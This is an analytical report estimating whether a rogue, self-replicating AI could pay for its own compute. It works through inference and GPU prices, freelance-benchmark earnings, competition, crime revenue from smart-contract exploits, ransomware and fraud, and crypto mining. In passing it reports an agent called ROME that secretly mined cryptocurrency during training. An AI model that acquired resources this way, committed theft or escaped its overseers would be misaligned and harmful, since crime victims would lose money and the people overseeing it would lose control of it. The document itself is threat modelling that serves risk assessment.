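*TreasuryQA Bench* lists Kimi at $3 per million input tokens, $0.30 for cached ones and $15 for output. At those rates, an hour of work would cost $5.86 with Sol's token use and $13.78 with Argon's. The eight-GPU server, at $27.92 an hour, becomes cheaper than paying per token once the AI can keep three to five instances working around the clock. This holds even if the server doesn't reach the assumed 1,000 tokens a second, as long as it can keep up with five agents.

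On the earlier assumptions, a full server would cost between a ninth and a quarter of the list price per instance. The provider's profit may explain part of the gap. K3 may also have more than a trillion parameters, or 1,000 tokens a second may be too optimistic for agents with long conversations.

Other open-weight models are much cheaper. At DeepSeek's list prices, an agent-hour in the same test would cost between $0.29 and $1.10, less than the $1.55 on the full server. The margin between renting hardware and buying access is thin for the small model too. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) gives the September price of Qwen3.5-27B on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, as $0.195 per million input tokens and $1.56 per million output tokens. If cached input cost a tenth of the input price, an agent-hour would cost between $0.40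 and $0.96. A rented H200 would have to run four to nine instances to be cheaper, and it could support at most nine.

A rogue AI that is a copy of a popular open-weight model needs very little money to begin. It can buy tokens for one instance, then rent a server when it has work for several. An AI whose weights leaked from a developer, or one that has altered its own weights, can't buy tokens this way because no provider offers its model. It has to host itself and pay for a whole server from the start. A leaked frontier model is the most capable candidate, but it also needs the most money to start.

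A rogue AI could hardly afford to buy a server at the start. According to IntuitionLabs, an eight-GPU H200 server costs an estimated $320,000 to $420,000, as much as 16 to 21 months of rent at $670 a day.

### The cost of a finished job

Clients pay for finished work, not for hours or tokens. *Cost-of-Pass* defines the expected cost of a correct solution as the cost of an attempt divided by the chance that it succeeds. If an attempt costs $2 and half of the attempts succeed, each correct solution costs $4 on average.

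A cheaper attempt can cost more overall if it fails more often. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Kimi K3 fixed one software bug in 47% of attempts when it thought briefly and had only the original bug report. With more thinking, it succeeded 99% of the time. At 47%, the AI needs 2.1 attempts on average, so thinking briefly saves money only if each attempt costs less than about half as much as one with more thinking. This assumes that the AI can tell which attempts failed; otherwise, it may deliver a failed fix to the client.

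List prices per token are a poor guide to the cost of running an instance, because models differ so much in how many tokens they use. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared eight leading reasoning models on nine kinds of task, and in 21.8% of the pairs the model with the lower list price cost more in total. Google's Gemini 3 Flash cost 22% more than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, although its list price was 78% lower. Costs per task also vary widely. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a study of agents that analyse data, a run with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost $8.46 per task, about 150 times as much as a run with the GLM model, which cost $0.055.

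Both amounts are small compared with a professional's wage. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, analysed tasks so long that the best agents complete them only half of the time, and found that the agents cost roughly 3% of what a person would. If that 3% is the cost of one attempt, each success costs about 6% on average.

*Compute as People*, by caseymilkweed, quotes an older evaluation with a similar result. More than 80% of the successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a software engineer would have cost at $143.61 an hour. That figure excludes failed runs, which the AI would also have to pay for.

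Taking the 6% at face value, an AI that charged the human price and had no other costs would have an m of about 17 and, with a 30-day reinvestment cycle, would double in a week. This is an upper bound on earnings because it ignores competition from other owners of the same model and assumes that clients tolerate a supplier that fails half of the time.

It does suggest that inference alone won't push m below 1 on jobs that an agent can do and a client will pay professional rates for. Agents' bills have risen sharply, raising the worry that this will change. Redwood Research attributes the rise to longer tasks, for which a person would also charge more, and finds no increase relative to human cost. Epoch AI, responding to Ord, likewise accepts that harder tasks often cost more to run because they need more steps. But larger jobs tie up more money before the client pays, which matters to an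 AI with little in reserve.

### Which way prices are moving

Published estimates of how fast inference gets cheaper run from nothing at all to 900-fold a year, largely because researchers hold different things constant.

Measured prices fall fastest when they track the cheapest model that reaches a given test score. In an early analysis by Epoch AI, token prices measured this way fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test and the score. Epoch's later report, Luke Emberson and David Roodman's *The Plunging Price of Thought* (September 2026), also accounts for the number of tokens each model uses and estimates that prices fall by a factor of 13 a year. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* gives an example from the report: answering a doctoral-level science question at a fixed standard cost $0.30 with OpenAI's o3 in January 2025 and $0.0004 with GPT-5.6 Luna less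 than 18 months later. Prices fall fastest for new abilities, by an average of 66% a quarter at first and 32% a quarter two years later, according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) also priced whole tests in *The Price of Progress*. Using data from April 2024 to November 2025, they found that the price fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. They attribute a factor of about 3 a year to better algorithms and the rest to better hardware and competition between providers. For the weakest models on the science test, the price fell by a factor of only 1.7 a year.

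Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, measured list prices across the whole market rather than only the lowest prices. Adjusted for capability, the price per token fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, but it did not fall in the last seven months of that period. An August version of the paper also reported a result for the price per completed task, but Zhu withdrew that result in November because the data could not show whether the price had risen or fallen. The token counts used for it came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had applied to every earlier month.

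For a rogue AI, the most useful number in Zhu's paper may be the decline in the list price of any given model, which was only about 7% a year. Nearly all of the savings came from new models that offered more for a similar price, and customers had to switch models to get them. Emberson and Roodman's 13-fold decline also assumes a user who always switches to the cheapest model that is good enough. A rogue AI that wants to run copies of itself can't switch, because a different model wouldn't be a copy of it. It could still get part of the faster decline by giving routine work to a cheaper model and keeping its own weights for planning.

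The AI in the rented-compute example earns $100 a day and pays $60 for GPUs and $20 for everything else, so its m is 1.25. The table shows its finances a year later if its GPU costs followed each trend while its income and other costs stayed the same.

| Price trend | GPU bill after a year | m | Doubling time at L = 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $60 | 1.25 | 93 days |
| Zhu, same model (down 7%) | $56 | 1.32 | 76 days |
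| Zhu, adjusted for capability (down 40%) | $36 | 1.79 | 36 days |
| Gundlach and colleagues (5 to 10 times cheaper) | $6–12 | 3.1–3.8 | 15–18 days |
| Epoch AI (13 times cheaper) | $5 | 4.1 | 15 days |

Even free inference would raise m only to 5 and cut the doubling time to 13 days, because the other $20 in costs would remain. Income is the least certain figure in the table, because competitors' costs fall too. If they cut their prices in proportion, m might not rise at all.

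An AI that hosts itself pays for GPUs rather than tokens, and GPU rents have not fallen as token prices have. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks the median posted price at 75 providers. For GPUs released from 2020 to 2023, including the H100 and H200, the median rose from $1.35 an hour in October 2024 to $1.60 in November 2026. For the newest generation, it rose from $2.12 to $5.45, although the mix of GPUs on offer changed over that time. If the $60 bill rose by 19%, as the older group's median did, it would reach $71, m would fall to 1.10 and the doubling time would lengthen from 93 days to 223.

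Newer chips do more work per hour, which offsets some of this. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that performance per dollar spent on AI chips has grown 49% a year since 2023. That figure applies to buyers of chips, and in a shortage the owners can keep the benefit by charging higher rents.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that running the best available models becomes 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, because the models are larger and reason for longer. If clients insisted on that level of quality, and the AI could get newer weights, even a threefold rise would take its GPU bill from $60 to $180 a day in a year. It would then have to earn $250 a day, instead of $100, to keep m at 1.25.

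## How much could it earn from ordinary paid work, and would competition take the profit?

An hour of an agent's work cost between about $0.30 and $14 in late 2026, depending on the model and on how much it read and wrote. A rogue AI grows only if customers pay it more than that, after allowing for the jobs it fails to win and the work they reject. On real freelance projects, the best agents tested in 2026 would earn about as much as they cost to run. If agents become much more profitable, every company that runs the same models can also use them to earn more, and competition may take most of the profit.

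### Freelance jobs with a known price

SWE-Lancer, a test that OpenAI released in 2025, was an early attempt to put a dollar value on an AI's work. It contains more than 1,400 software jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork, worth over $1 million in total, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). Some are programming jobs, from small bug fixes to features worth $32,000, and a model passes if its software works. The rest are management jobs, in which the model chooses between technical proposals and passes if it picks the same one as the manager who originally hired for the job. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 26.2% of the programming jobs and 44.9% of the management jobs. The jobs it passed were worth about $403,000 in total.

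Nobody paid the model that $403,000, and part of it was for judging proposals rather than writing software. Software also suits AI unusually well. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents on a much wider range of work, and the agents scored far lower. They collected 240 finished projects, mostly from Upwork freelancers, including floor plans, animations, product designs and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, though a few expensive ones raised the average to $633. Each agent received the client's brief and files. Three people then compared its work with the professional's and decided by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it.

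The best agent at the time, Manus, met that standard on 2.5% of the projects, worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. Many failures were crude. Agents delivered corrupt or empty files and, in one case, an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

Less than eight months later, Anthropic's Fable 5 had raised the best score to 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. Some early reports gave Fable 5 a score of 16.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the 16.1% figure covered only 218 projects, because the US government had restricted access to the model before the evaluators could finish.

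We can turn these scores into a rough ratio of revenue to spending because the testers capped what each agent could spend on a project. The cap was $30 in the original test, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, and later $50, or $150 for Fable 5. Expected revenue per attempt is the acceptance rate times the price of an accepted project. The lower figures below use a price of $287, the average value of the six projects that Manus completed, and the higher figures use $633, the overall average.

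| Agent | Work accepted | Spending cap per project | Expected revenue per attempt | m if the agent spends the full cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | $30 | $7–16 | 0.24–0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $50 | $18–40 | 0.36–0.79 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 | $24–53 | 0.48–1.05 |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $150 | $45–100 | 0.30–0.67 |

The true ratios were probably higher, because the Center for AI Safety set the later caps so that most projects would finish below them. Fable 5 would break even if it spent an average of $45 to $100 per attempt. The higher revenue figures may also be more accurate for the 2026 models, because their success rate did not fall on projects that had taken people longer. If those projects also paid more, the models did not succeed only on low-paid work.

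These figures are far below the m of about 17 calculated from Redwood Research's cost comparison. That comparison covered tasks that agents complete half of the time, whereas the Remote Labor Index includes many that agents almost never complete. Mazeika and colleagues found that the early successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and code for data visualisations, so a rogue AI could waste fewer attempts by bidding only on such jobs.

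A rogue AI would also need to know when its work was good enough to deliver. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that opened each file and decided whether a client would accept it. The judge approved 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted only 6.25%. Even if the judge approved every acceptable project, about two-thirds of the work it approved was unacceptable. For Opus 4.8, over half of the approved work was unacceptable. One of GPT-5.5's failures was an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator. The client had asked for a render of a 3D model, and someone had to open the model to notice that the picture wasn't one.

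Scale Labs' results also include no open-weight models, so the 15.8% applies to a rogue AI only if it has a leaked copy of Fable 5 or something equally capable.

### Agents that run a shop

Running a business involves more than completing jobs that clients have already specified. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) tested more of the work by having an AI, nicknamed Claudius, run a small office shop, where it chose products, set prices and dealt with customers. In the first phase, Anthropic and the evaluation company Andon Labs ran Claudius on Claude Sonnet 3.7 for about a month. It lost money and gave items away. After an employee questioned offering a staff discount when nearly all the customers were staff, Claudius announced that it would end discount codes, but it brought them back within days.

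The second phase used newer models, better tools and a second AI as chief executive. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic attributed much of the improvement to procedures, such as making Claudius research costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The AI chief executive seems to have contributed little. It cut discounts by about 80% but tripled the number of refunds, and it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them.

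The sums were small. In one message, the chief executive praised a day's revenue of $408.75 as 208% of target, so the target was about $197. At its minimum margin of 50% per sale, a day on target would leave about $98 after paying for the goods. That would cover renting one H200 for $84 a day, but not a server able to run a large model, which rents for $670 a day. An AI that bought tokens only when a customer sent a message could spend much less, although its income would still support few copies.

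People also did much of the work. Claudius could not access a payment interface, so a person had to approve each purchase. People delivered the goods, stacked the shelves and rescued the AI from bad deals, including a plan to sell onion futures, which US law prohibits. Its customers were colleagues in the same building, so it did not need to advertise.

Andon Labs later opened a street shop in San Francisco, where an AI agent called Luna decides what to stock and what to charge (Bloomberg, *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles*, 2026). *When an AI agent opens a new store* reports that the shop had taken only $2,000 by then. Backlund of Andon Labs thought Luna could do each of the basic tasks but might lack the strategic ability to make a profit. The low revenue is more informative than the lack of profit, because an online business would avoid the costs of premises and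 staff.

Andon Labs also has a simulated version of the problem, Vending-Bench, but Anthropic set up a real shop partly because it thought simulations were limited in what they could show. Neither shop tested whether an agent could pay for its own survival, though other experiments have tried to test this.

### From a finished job to money it can spend

The total value of the benchmark tasks an AI completes is the most it could have earned if somebody had already hired it. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed three such benchmarks, including the Remote Labor Index, and concluded that the tasks were too self-contained for even a high score to imply that AI could do a whole profession's work. Real clients often discover what they want after seeing the first draft, but the Remote Labor Index leaves out jobs that require talking to the client,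 and its organisers checked that every brief contained enough information to finish the work.

To get work, a new seller has to pass the platform's identity checks and persuade someone to hire it without any reviews. The lack of reviews may be becoming less of an obstacle. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) reports on a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA, who followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers through 2.26 million contracts. After ChatGPT appeared, profiles, education, job history and ratings together became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who got hired in the kinds of work most exposed to AI, while the freelancer's hourly rate became more useful. A seller with no history can therefore compete more easily on price, but it would earn less by doing so.

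Keeping the work is harder. If clients rejected five jobs out of six, as the Fable 5 result implies for randomly chosen projects, the AI's account would soon have terrible reviews. The AI could hire people to fix its mistakes, but agents are not yet good at that either. Upwork's chief executive, Hayden Brown, told Semafor that clients' agents had begun posting jobs for people on the site, with little success so far (Edgecliffe-Johnson, 2026, *Upwork’s CEO on the AI agents that try to hire human workers*).

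Then the AI has to wait for its money. Under Upwork's terms as of 2025, a client had up to 14 days to review a fixed-price job before the platform released the payment automatically, and the money then took another five days to become available. For hourly work, the money arrived about ten days after the end of the working week. Fiverr, another large marketplace, typically held payment for 14 days after an order was complete. Platforms revise these terms, so the estimates of L that follow are approximate.

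With a quick client, a fixed-price job might take one day to do, two to review, five for the hold, and two to withdraw the money and start a new server, for a reinvestment cycle L of 10 days. A slower job might take two days to do, the full 14 for review, five for the hold, and four to withdraw and spend the money, for an L of 25 days. At m = 1.5, the doubling time would be 17 days for the quick job and 43 for the slower one, compared with 51 for the 30-day cycle used so far. The platform's fee also matters, especially near break-even, where a 10% fee turns an m of 1.1 into 0.99.

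A rogue AI could reinvest its revenue sooner if customers paid in advance. In the second phase of Project Vend, Anthropic gave Claudius a way to collect payment before it ordered the goods. A rogue AI that sold directly to customers this way could reinvest within a day or two, and its growth would then depend mainly on how quickly it found new customers.

### The competition argument

Suppose an AI earns $100 a day and costs $80 to run. Anyone who can rent a server can make the same 25% with a copy of the same model, and companies that notice will start more copies. These offer the same work to the same clients, which pushes the price down, and they need GPUs, which pushes rents up. When the AI earns $90 and costs $85, m (revenue divided by cost) has fallen from 1.25 to 1.06. Adding copies is still profitable at that point, so companies will keep adding them until another copy is no longer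 worth starting.

This argument holds even if the companies are less autonomous than the rogue AI. A firm whose staff set up the servers and shut down faulty copies can compete just as well, and it can start before AI can survive without people. By the time a rogue AI could run the whole loop alone, such firms might already have taken the profit it would depend on.

Clients also compete with it, because they can run the model themselves. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) compares work on Upwork with what people do in ChatGPT. Work that was relatively more common in ChatGPT tended to lose share on Upwork. This work includes much writing and advice, which agents do comparatively well, while Upwork clients are more likely to want technical projects and visual production. The jobs still on offer are therefore often ones that agents score badly on.

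Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) reports that project postings on Upwork fell in 11 of 12 main categories, with drops of 32% in writing and 20% in translation. Upwork told investors that AI was reducing business from contracts worth $500 or less. Entry-level projects, where a new seller would normally start, fell by 29.3% in the first half of 2026, compared with 19.1% for the whole market.

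*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2025) simulated a marketplace in which eight language models and two simple bidding programs competed for jobs. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, won the largest share by bidding an average of 55% of the client's budget. When the agents could see the previous round's winning prices, they undercut one another and prices kept falling. A seller paid 55% of the budget breaks even only if its m at the full price would be at least 1.82.

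In these experiments, a simulated skill level, rather than the language model, determined the quality of the work, so the results are about bidding. They suggest that AI agents with no minimum wage will cut prices without being told to. Most of the work may also go to the agents with the best reputations, because one agent can take many jobs at once. This happened when every job needed the same skill, but with 64 kinds of job the work was spread much more evenly.

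### Where m settles

If competition removed all the excess profit, legal firms would still need an ordinary return on their investment. With a return of 10% a year and a 20-day cycle, m would be about 1.005. A rogue AI with the same costs and prices would have the same m and would double in about 7.3 years.

The rogue AI's costs and prices would probably differ from those of legal firms. If its costs were 10% higher, m would be 0.91 and its funds would halve every 154 days. If they were 10% lower, m would be 1.12 and its funds would double every 125 days. In long-run equilibrium, its growth would depend on whether it could do the same work more cheaply than a legal firm.

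According to a July 2026 version of the competition argument, a rogue AI couldn't profit from ordinary paid work. Hosting a large model well is difficult and expensive without economies of scale, and the AI would be bidding for servers against companies and governments with better models and much more money. Its earnings would depend on how capable it is compared with everyone else at the time, and a fixed set of weights falls further behind every month. For example, someone who had GPT-3 in 2011, when no other program could write nearly as well, could have become rich, but a business built on it today would quickly fail because its competitors have far better models.

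In the 10% example, a weaker model might also have to charge 20% less. Then m would fall to 0.73, and the AI's funds would halve every 44 days.

A copy of a popular open-weight model has a smaller disadvantage in hosting, because it can buy tokens from a large provider instead of running its own servers. The disadvantage in quality also matters less for simple work, where clients would pay little more for a better model.

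### What could keep a margin open

A rogue AI has no owner to pay, but this saves it little, because in equilibrium the owners of legal firms receive only the ordinary return, which is 0.5% per cycle in the example. Without that expense, a rogue AI could survive at an m of exactly 1, when investors would close a firm and put their money elsewhere, but it would not grow.

Savings on staff, taxes and legal compliance could matter more. If these made up 20% of a law-abiding firm's costs and the rogue AI avoided them all, its m would be 1.26 and it would double in 61 days. The 20% is an illustration, and the advantage would shrink as law-abiding firms replaced their own staff with AI. The rogue AI may also have to charge less because it can't sign enforceable contracts or accept liability, which would offset some of the savings.

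The rogue AI may also take work that legitimate firms refuse. Some of this work is lawful but would damage a company's reputation, such as writing essays that students hand in as their own. Some of it is crime, which has different costs and returns. Less scrupulous sellers and other rogue AIs would compete for this work, but reputable firms would not, so the price might stay above cost for longer. How much a population of AIs could earn this way depends on how many customers want such work.

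Competition would also take time to remove the profit, because competitors must first notice it and rent servers. If demand grows faster than they can add copies, prices need not fall to cost. Figures from Upwork (2026) offer some support. The number of new contracts for generative AI and creative production grew by 90% in a year while earnings per contract fell by 13%, which implies that total earnings rose by about 65%. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a joint study with Upwork, also found that AI-related projects had larger budgets.

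Much of the growth is in work that a rogue AI would find hard to win. Upwork reports that the volume of professional services in which an expert uses AI grew by 72%, while earnings rose by 22%. Upwork clients are paying for judgment and for someone who will take responsibility for the result. According to Huxiu, clients ask for expert-level experience in nearly half of the AI-related IT projects on Upwork.

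If the rogue AI does win profitable work, its growth before the profit disappears depends on how quickly m falls. Let m decline at a constant proportional rate r per day. Adding up the growth until m reaches 1 gives:

**doublings before break-even = (ln m)² / (2 × r × L × ln 2)**

The next table starts from m = 1.5 with a 20-day cycle.

| Fall in m per year | Time until break-even | Doublings by then | Total growth |
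|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 2.9 years | 15.5 | about 48,000-fold |
| 50% | 7 months | 3.1 | 8.7-fold |
| 90% | 2 months | 0.9 | 1.9-fold |

The 13% matches the fall in Upwork's earnings per contract. It may be too slow, because sellers on Upwork are mostly people, who can't copy themselves when they see a profit. Smaller contracts could also account for some of the fall. The 90% is close to what would happen if competitors passed on the whole 13-fold yearly fall in inference prices that Epoch AI estimated, while the rogue AI's own costs stayed the same. That is probably too fast, since a rogue AI could give some of its work to cheaper models. The calculation also assumes the rogue AI's own copies don't push prices down, which is hard to believe of a 48,000-fold increase.

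The starting margin has an even larger effect, because the number of doublings rises with the square of ln m. If m falls by 50% a year, an AI that starts at 1.1 completes about a sixth of a doubling before its profit disappears, and one that starts at 3 completes about 23. Competition therefore gives little protection against an AI that can do valuable work nobody else can yet sell. A rogue AI running a public open-weight model is unlikely to be in that position, since everyone else can download the same model on the same day. One running a leaked, unreleased model might be in that position until the developer or a rival sells something as good.

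## How much could it earn from crime?

Reputable firms stay out of crime, so they can't compete away the profit. A single theft can also pay for months of running costs, whereas the median project in the Remote Labor Index paid $200. But a thief can usually empty a target only once, and other criminals are after the same money.

### A simulated profit of 6%

The most direct evidence comes from smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and move cryptocurrency automatically. A flaw in one can let an outsider take the money, so researchers can put a dollar value on the flaw. In a project for Anthropic published in December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues tested AI agents on simulated copies of a blockchain, where the agents could not steal real money. The agents examined 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws. OpenAI's GPT-5 found two new flaws and wrote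 programs to exploit them that would have brought in $3,694. Using GPT-5 cost $3,476 in API fees.

Dividing revenue by cost gives a revenue ratio m of 1.06. The AI's doubling time would be about 11 days if it could spend the money again after one day, and about 340 days if it had to wait 30 days.

Neither number is a forecast, because the AI would run out of contracts after the first scan. If it could keep doubling its money every 11 days, $3,476 would become about $15 trillion within a year. But the 2,849 contracts came from six months of new deployments on one blockchain, or about 16 a day. Scanning new ones at that rate would cost $19 a day and bring in about $20, for a profit of $1.19 a day no matter how much money the AI had to invest. Extra copies wouldn't help either. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scanned the same contracts and found the same two flaws, so running both agents raised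 the cost without raising revenue.

Other people also found the flaws. An anonymous volunteer rescued the money that the first flaw exposed. Four days after the agents discovered the second, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000.

The ratio of 1.06 is also very uncertain, because it depends on only two flaws. If GPT-5 had found only the larger one, worth about $2,500, m would have been 0.72. The same flaw could have yielded nearly $19,000 at its peak in June, which would have raised m to 5.8. The cost figure covers only API fees, and another $218 in expenses would have wiped out the profit. The simulation also gave each agent a million units of the blockchain's own currency, far more than a new rogue AI could expect to have.

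An AI with little money could easily run out before it found a flawed contract. GPT-5 spent an average of $1,738 for each flawed contract it found. If such contracts are scattered at random, an AI that starts with that amount has a 37% chance of spending it all and finding nothing. The rented-compute formula uses average returns, so it is a poor predictor of what happens to a single AI with a small budget.

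Xiao and colleagues expect exploitable flaws to get cheaper to find. Over four generations of Claude models, the median number of tokens needed for a successful exploit fell by 70%, so the same budget bought about 3.4 times as many exploits. If GPT-5's costs fell by that factor and its revenue stayed the same, m would rise to 3.6. But rivals' costs would fall too, and more of them would be looking for the same flaws.

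### What doubled every 1.3 months

The same study found that simulated exploit revenue had doubled about every 1.3 months (roughly 40 days) over the previous year. This rate measures the improvement from one model to the next, so it is not an estimate of how fast a rogue AI's revenue would grow.

The researchers tested successive models on a fixed set of contracts that real attackers had exploited in 2025, after the models' training data ended. The newest model, Claude Opus 4.5, was tested on fewer contracts because its training data ended later. In a year, the simulated takings rose from $5,000 to $4.6 million, which is nearly ten doublings. None of the models reinvested its takings or ran more copies of itself. A rogue AI with fixed weights could follow this trend only by getting hold of newer models.

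Most of the rise also came from a few rich targets. Two flaws accounted for 92% of the total value of successful exploits. Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million of its $3.7 million from one case, where GPT-5 took only $1.12 million.

Real attackers had already exploited every contract in the collection, so the models didn't have to search for flawed ones. A follow-up in June 2026, *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), made the search even easier. It collected 541 past exploits and tested agents on 200 of them. The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, took $57.4 million in simulation at a cost of $2.39 per case, or about $478 in total. Its simulated revenue was therefore roughly 120,000 times its cost.

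That isn't a usable m, because the benchmark gave the agent the flawed contract, the type of flaw and its location in the code. In the 2025 scan, by contrast, GPT-5 spent nearly all of its budget on the 2,847 contracts that yielded nothing. Some of the exploits in *CyberChainBench* date to 2020 and come from a public collection, so the models may also have seen them in training.

The results are more informative about which models could do the work. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, took $44.7 million at a cost of $0.37 per case, so a rogue AI might not need a leaked frontier model to exploit a flaw it had already found. Another open-weight model, Kimi K2.6, took only $0.2 million.

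Huang and colleagues also found that, in the 539 cases with a verified profit, the median attacker made $49,000 but the mean was $2.1 million. One attack brought in $513 million, nearly half of the $1.1 billion total. A rogue AI's income from this kind of theft would depend heavily on whether it reached one of the few very rich targets before other attackers did.

### What criminals take in a year

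Criminals' current income gives a rough ceiling on what a rogue AI could take from them, but published totals mix that income with victims' losses.

Ransomware is software that blocks access to a victim's computers until the victim pays. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) puts reported ransomware losses at $32.3 million. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, found about $820 million in payments to ransomware gangs in the same year, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. Chainalysis expects that total to reach $900 million as it identifies more payments. The FBI's figure is much lower because it covers only complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, some victims give no amount, and it normally leaves out lost business and repairs. The $820 million is the better figure for estimating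 a rogue AI's income.

Victims of business email fraud, in which criminals trick companies into sending them money, told the FBI they lost about $3 billion in 2025. The criminals kept less than victims sent, because banks and the police stopped some of the transfers. The FBI's recovery team stepped in on 3,900 fraud cases of all kinds and froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion that criminals had tried to take, but the frozen money equals less than 4% of all online fraud losses reported that year. The $3 billion excludes unreported fraud, which could easily exceed the amount frozen.

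Cryptocurrency theft is larger. Chainalysis estimated that thieves stole cryptocurrency worth more than $3.4 billion in 2025, and that North Korea was responsible for roughly 59% of it (Garcia, 2025, *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto—again*). The thieves may not manage to spend all they took.

An instance on a full eight-GPU server costs about $1.55 an hour, or $13,600 a year. One that buys an expensive model's tokens at list price might cost $14 an hour, or $123,000 a year. The table divides each total by both costs.

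| Crime | Total for 2025 | What the total measures | Most instances at $1.55 an hour | Most instances at $14 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware | $820 million | Payments to criminals | 60,000 | 6,700 |
| Business email fraud | $3.05 billion | Losses reported to the FBI | 224,000 | 25,000 |
| Cryptocurrency theft | $3.4 billion | Value of what thieves took | 250,000 | 28,000 |
| All internet crime reported to the FBI | $20.9 billion | Losses, including business email fraud | 1.5 million | 170,000 |

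To support this many instances, the AI would have to take all the money that criminals now make and have no costs besides inference, and it would still only break even.

The first three totals add up to about $7.3 billion, enough for 535,000 instances at the lower cost. Ånestrand's scenario has a million rogue instances in early 2027, which would cost $13.6 billion a year to run. If they lived on these three crimes alone, they would need almost twice what all the world's criminals are known to make from them. (The AIs in his scenario also do legal work, and some have backers.)

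The size of these markets is no obstacle to growth from a handful of instances to a few thousand, but it becomes a serious one at a few hundred thousand. One percent of the $7.3 billion would support about 5,400 instances. An AI that started with 18 instances on one server could double eight times before it needed that much revenue.

### Why each extra copy earns less

Crime could pay very well for the first few copies. The median ransom payment in 2025 was $59,556, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%*, and 28% of victims paid. Multiplying the two gives about $16,700 per victim, which is more than the cost of one instance's hardware for a year. We can't calculate m from this without knowing how many attempts fail for each one that succeeds, and payment records don't include failed attempts.

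Whatever m is at first, it falls as the population grows. If 10,000 rogue instances took the whole $820 million in ransom payments, each would receive $82,000 a year and m would be about 6. With 60,000 instances, m would be 1, and with 120,000 it would be 0.5. The fall would probably begin well before the AI had the whole market, because the first copies would go after the richest and least protected targets.

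Victims also adapt. In 2025 the number of attacks that ransomware gangs claimed rose by 50%, but total payments fell by 8% because the share of victims who paid fell to a record low. Payments per claimed attack therefore fell by about 39%, or by a third if the total eventually reaches $900 million, even though the median payment more than quadrupled. A rogue AI could likewise add thousands more attacks without earning more money.

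The amount available to criminals can grow. Losses reported to the FBI doubled in about three years, from $10.3 billion in 2022 to $20.9 billion in 2025. Cheap AI labour could also make it worthwhile to attack targets that human criminals ignore. The two flaws in the smart-contract simulation were worth $1,000 to $2,500 each, far less than the $49,000 median in past attacks. But a population that doubled every month would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, and no criminal market has grown nearly that fast. Human criminals can also use the same models, and the FBI already classes complaints with $893 million in losses as AI-related.

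Crime also makes it harder to assume that nobody is looking for the AI. A company that has lost $100,000 has a reason to investigate, unlike a client who is happy with a finished job. Its bank and the police may go after the thief without suspecting that it is an AI. The FBI's recovery team froze 58% of the money in the cases where it stepped in. If the same share of all an AI's takings were frozen, an m of 2 would drop to 0.83 and the AI would shrink. An unhindered estimate is therefore more likely to overstate growth from crime than growth from ordinary work.

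### Cryptocurrency mining

Mining cryptocurrency means doing computations its network needs in exchange for new coins. It requires no clients, and no victims except perhaps the hardware's owner. The best-known case of an AI doing it is ROME, an Alibaba-affiliated agent that mined without instructions during its own training. According to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026), the mining set off internal security alarms, and the research team then tightened ROME's restrictions and changed its training to prevent a repeat. Axios gives no figure for ROME's earnings.

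Unlike ROME, a rogue AI that had to rent its GPUs would almost certainly lose money by mining. An H200 rents for about $84 a day. If it could mine more than $84 worth of coins a day, its owner would mine with it instead of renting it out. Electricity, the owner's main running cost, comes to less than $2 a day for an H200 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Whenever mining pays much more than that, people with idle GPUs have a reason to start mining, which lowers the income per GPU. GPU miners also lost their main source of income in September 2022, when Ethereum stopped using mining, and Bitcoin has long been mined with specialised chips instead.

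Even if an H200 earned $5 a day, three times the cost of its electricity, a rogue AI that rented the GPU would have an m of 0.06 and lose 94 cents of every dollar it spent. Mining pays out quickly, but when m is below 1, a shorter reinvestment cycle only makes the AI run out of money sooner.

Mining would be a poor basis for rapid growth, even on cheap hardware. A network typically issues a roughly fixed number of coins per day and divides them among miners in proportion to their computing power. A miner with a tiny share can double its income by doubling its hardware, but one that already supplies half of the network's power would raise its share only to two-thirds, and its income by a third.

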